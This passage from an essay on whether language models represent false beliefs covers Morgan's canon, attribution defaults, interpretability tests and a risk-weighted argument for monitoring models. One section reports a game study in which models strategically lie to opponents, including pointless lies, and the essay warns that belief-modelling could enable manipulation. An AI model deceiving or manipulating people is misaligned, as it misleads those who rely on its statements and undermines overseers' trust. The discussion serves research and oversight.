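The reply succeeds against anyone who infers a general understanding of minds from false-belief stories, but it is less successful against the modest claim that the model represents what Alice takes to be true. A belief is a record that can be out of date, and a mind might represent beliefs with the same machinery it uses for photographs. To rule out the modest claim, the sceptic would have to show that the model treats Alice's record just like a photograph, for example that it doesn't use the record to predict what she will do if she wants tacos.

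### Who sets the default?

The reply from mechanism depends on evidence, but on the default reading a sceptic would not need evidence to prefer the lower explanation. Some researchers do apply this default when they study models. *Doing Things with Words* (2025), which tested whether GPT-4 could choose suitable actions in false-belief situations, advises preferring a simpler explanation whenever it is sufficient. By contrast, Grzankowski and colleagues would treat a system that converses like something with a mind as having one until there is a reason not to.

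Both defaults apply to the same models and answers, and nothing in the models favours either. Researchers who study imitation have a reason to distrust first impressions, but that reason comes from evidence about how models learn, not from a rule that favours the lower explanation. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, mention Morgan's rule in their history of animal research. For testing AI agents, they instead draw on de Waal's lesson that failing to detect a capacity does not show that it is absent.

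Evidentialists would accept neither default, but people who use these systems still have to make decisions. Over-attribution could lead someone to trust a model too much. For example, a clinic might rely on a model to notice what a patient has misunderstood, although it handles only simple stories well. Sahin and colleagues cite a test using deliberately difficult stories, on which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 9 per cent. The harm from under-attributing abilities to an animal often falls on the animal, but with a model it may fall on people, because a system that can work out what someone believes is better able to manipulate them.

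Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model can represent false beliefs reliably. For a clinic deciding whether to rely on the model, wrongly assuming that it has this faculty might be nine times as bad as wrongly assuming that it lacks it, so the clinic should rely on it only if the probability is above 90 per cent. For a team deciding whether to monitor the model for manipulation, wrongly assuming that it lacks the faculty might be nine times as bad, so the team should monitor it if the probability is above 10 per cent. At 50 per cent, the clinic is therefore right to treat the model as lacking the faculty, and the team is right to treat it as having the faculty.

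Deception by AI agents raises the same issue. In Ackerman's game, a model can give up half a point to lie to an opponent. The lie makes sense if the opponent would otherwise answer correctly, but is a waste if the opponent is already wrong. Models that wrote out their reasoning lied more often than those that did not, and were much better at choosing when to lie. Some also told pointless lies. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models that Ackerman tested lied less than their predecessors.

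To lie in the full sense, the model would have to intend the opponent to believe something false. The lower explanation is that it has learned from stories and games what players do in such a position, and Ackerman does not rule this out. Morgan faced a similar choice with the Maltese terrier that skipped part of its walk round the table. A person who acts on the false statement is misled either way, so an operator has reason to guard against it before anyone knows which explanation is right. The choice between them matters more for what the operator does next. Removing the situation that triggers the behavior might be enough if the model has only learned a routine, but a model that works out what people believe might find other ways to mislead them. An operator who wrongly assumes the model can do this could put a lot of effort into looking for schemes that do not exist.

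### Opening the clock

In Morgan's analogy, a chronometer that can take other timepieces apart judges them by how closely their works resemble its own. By that standard, a language model is like a kitchen clock, because its parts differ from neurons in many ways. Morgan would probably have declined to give an opinion about it.

Researchers who can alter a running model have an option that the chronometer example did not offer. They can copy activity from one run into another and see how the output changes. Prakash and colleagues learned that one pattern of activity in Llama determines which drink the model retrieves, and they did not need to find anything brain-like in it to do so. They proposed a series of steps, predicted the effect of changing each one and checked the result.

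The three explanations of Sally's basket therefore have different consequences inside the model. If the model relied on memorised stories, the parts it uses to answer should be specific to such stories. If it tracks who saw what, changing its record of who can see whom should change its answer. If it represents beliefs as such, some state should play the same role whether Alice saw the truck, heard about it or guessed. Sahin and colleagues did not test whether the same heads keep track of a character who sees something and later receives false information about it. Such a test would help distinguish tracking from belief, and researchers could run it without first agreeing which explanation is lower.

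They would still have to agree on what counts as a belief. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that some accounts require a believer to feel discomfort when evidence goes against the belief, while others are lenient enough to count a chess computer as a believer. Even given a complete description of the heads and their effects, the system could have beliefs on one account and not the other.

Studying a model's internal mechanisms also requires access to its weights. The such studies described here used models whose weights anyone can download, but companies keep the weights of many leading models private. Outside researchers can study those models only through their behavior, so testing them on well-chosen variations of the story is still the main way to tell the explanations apart.
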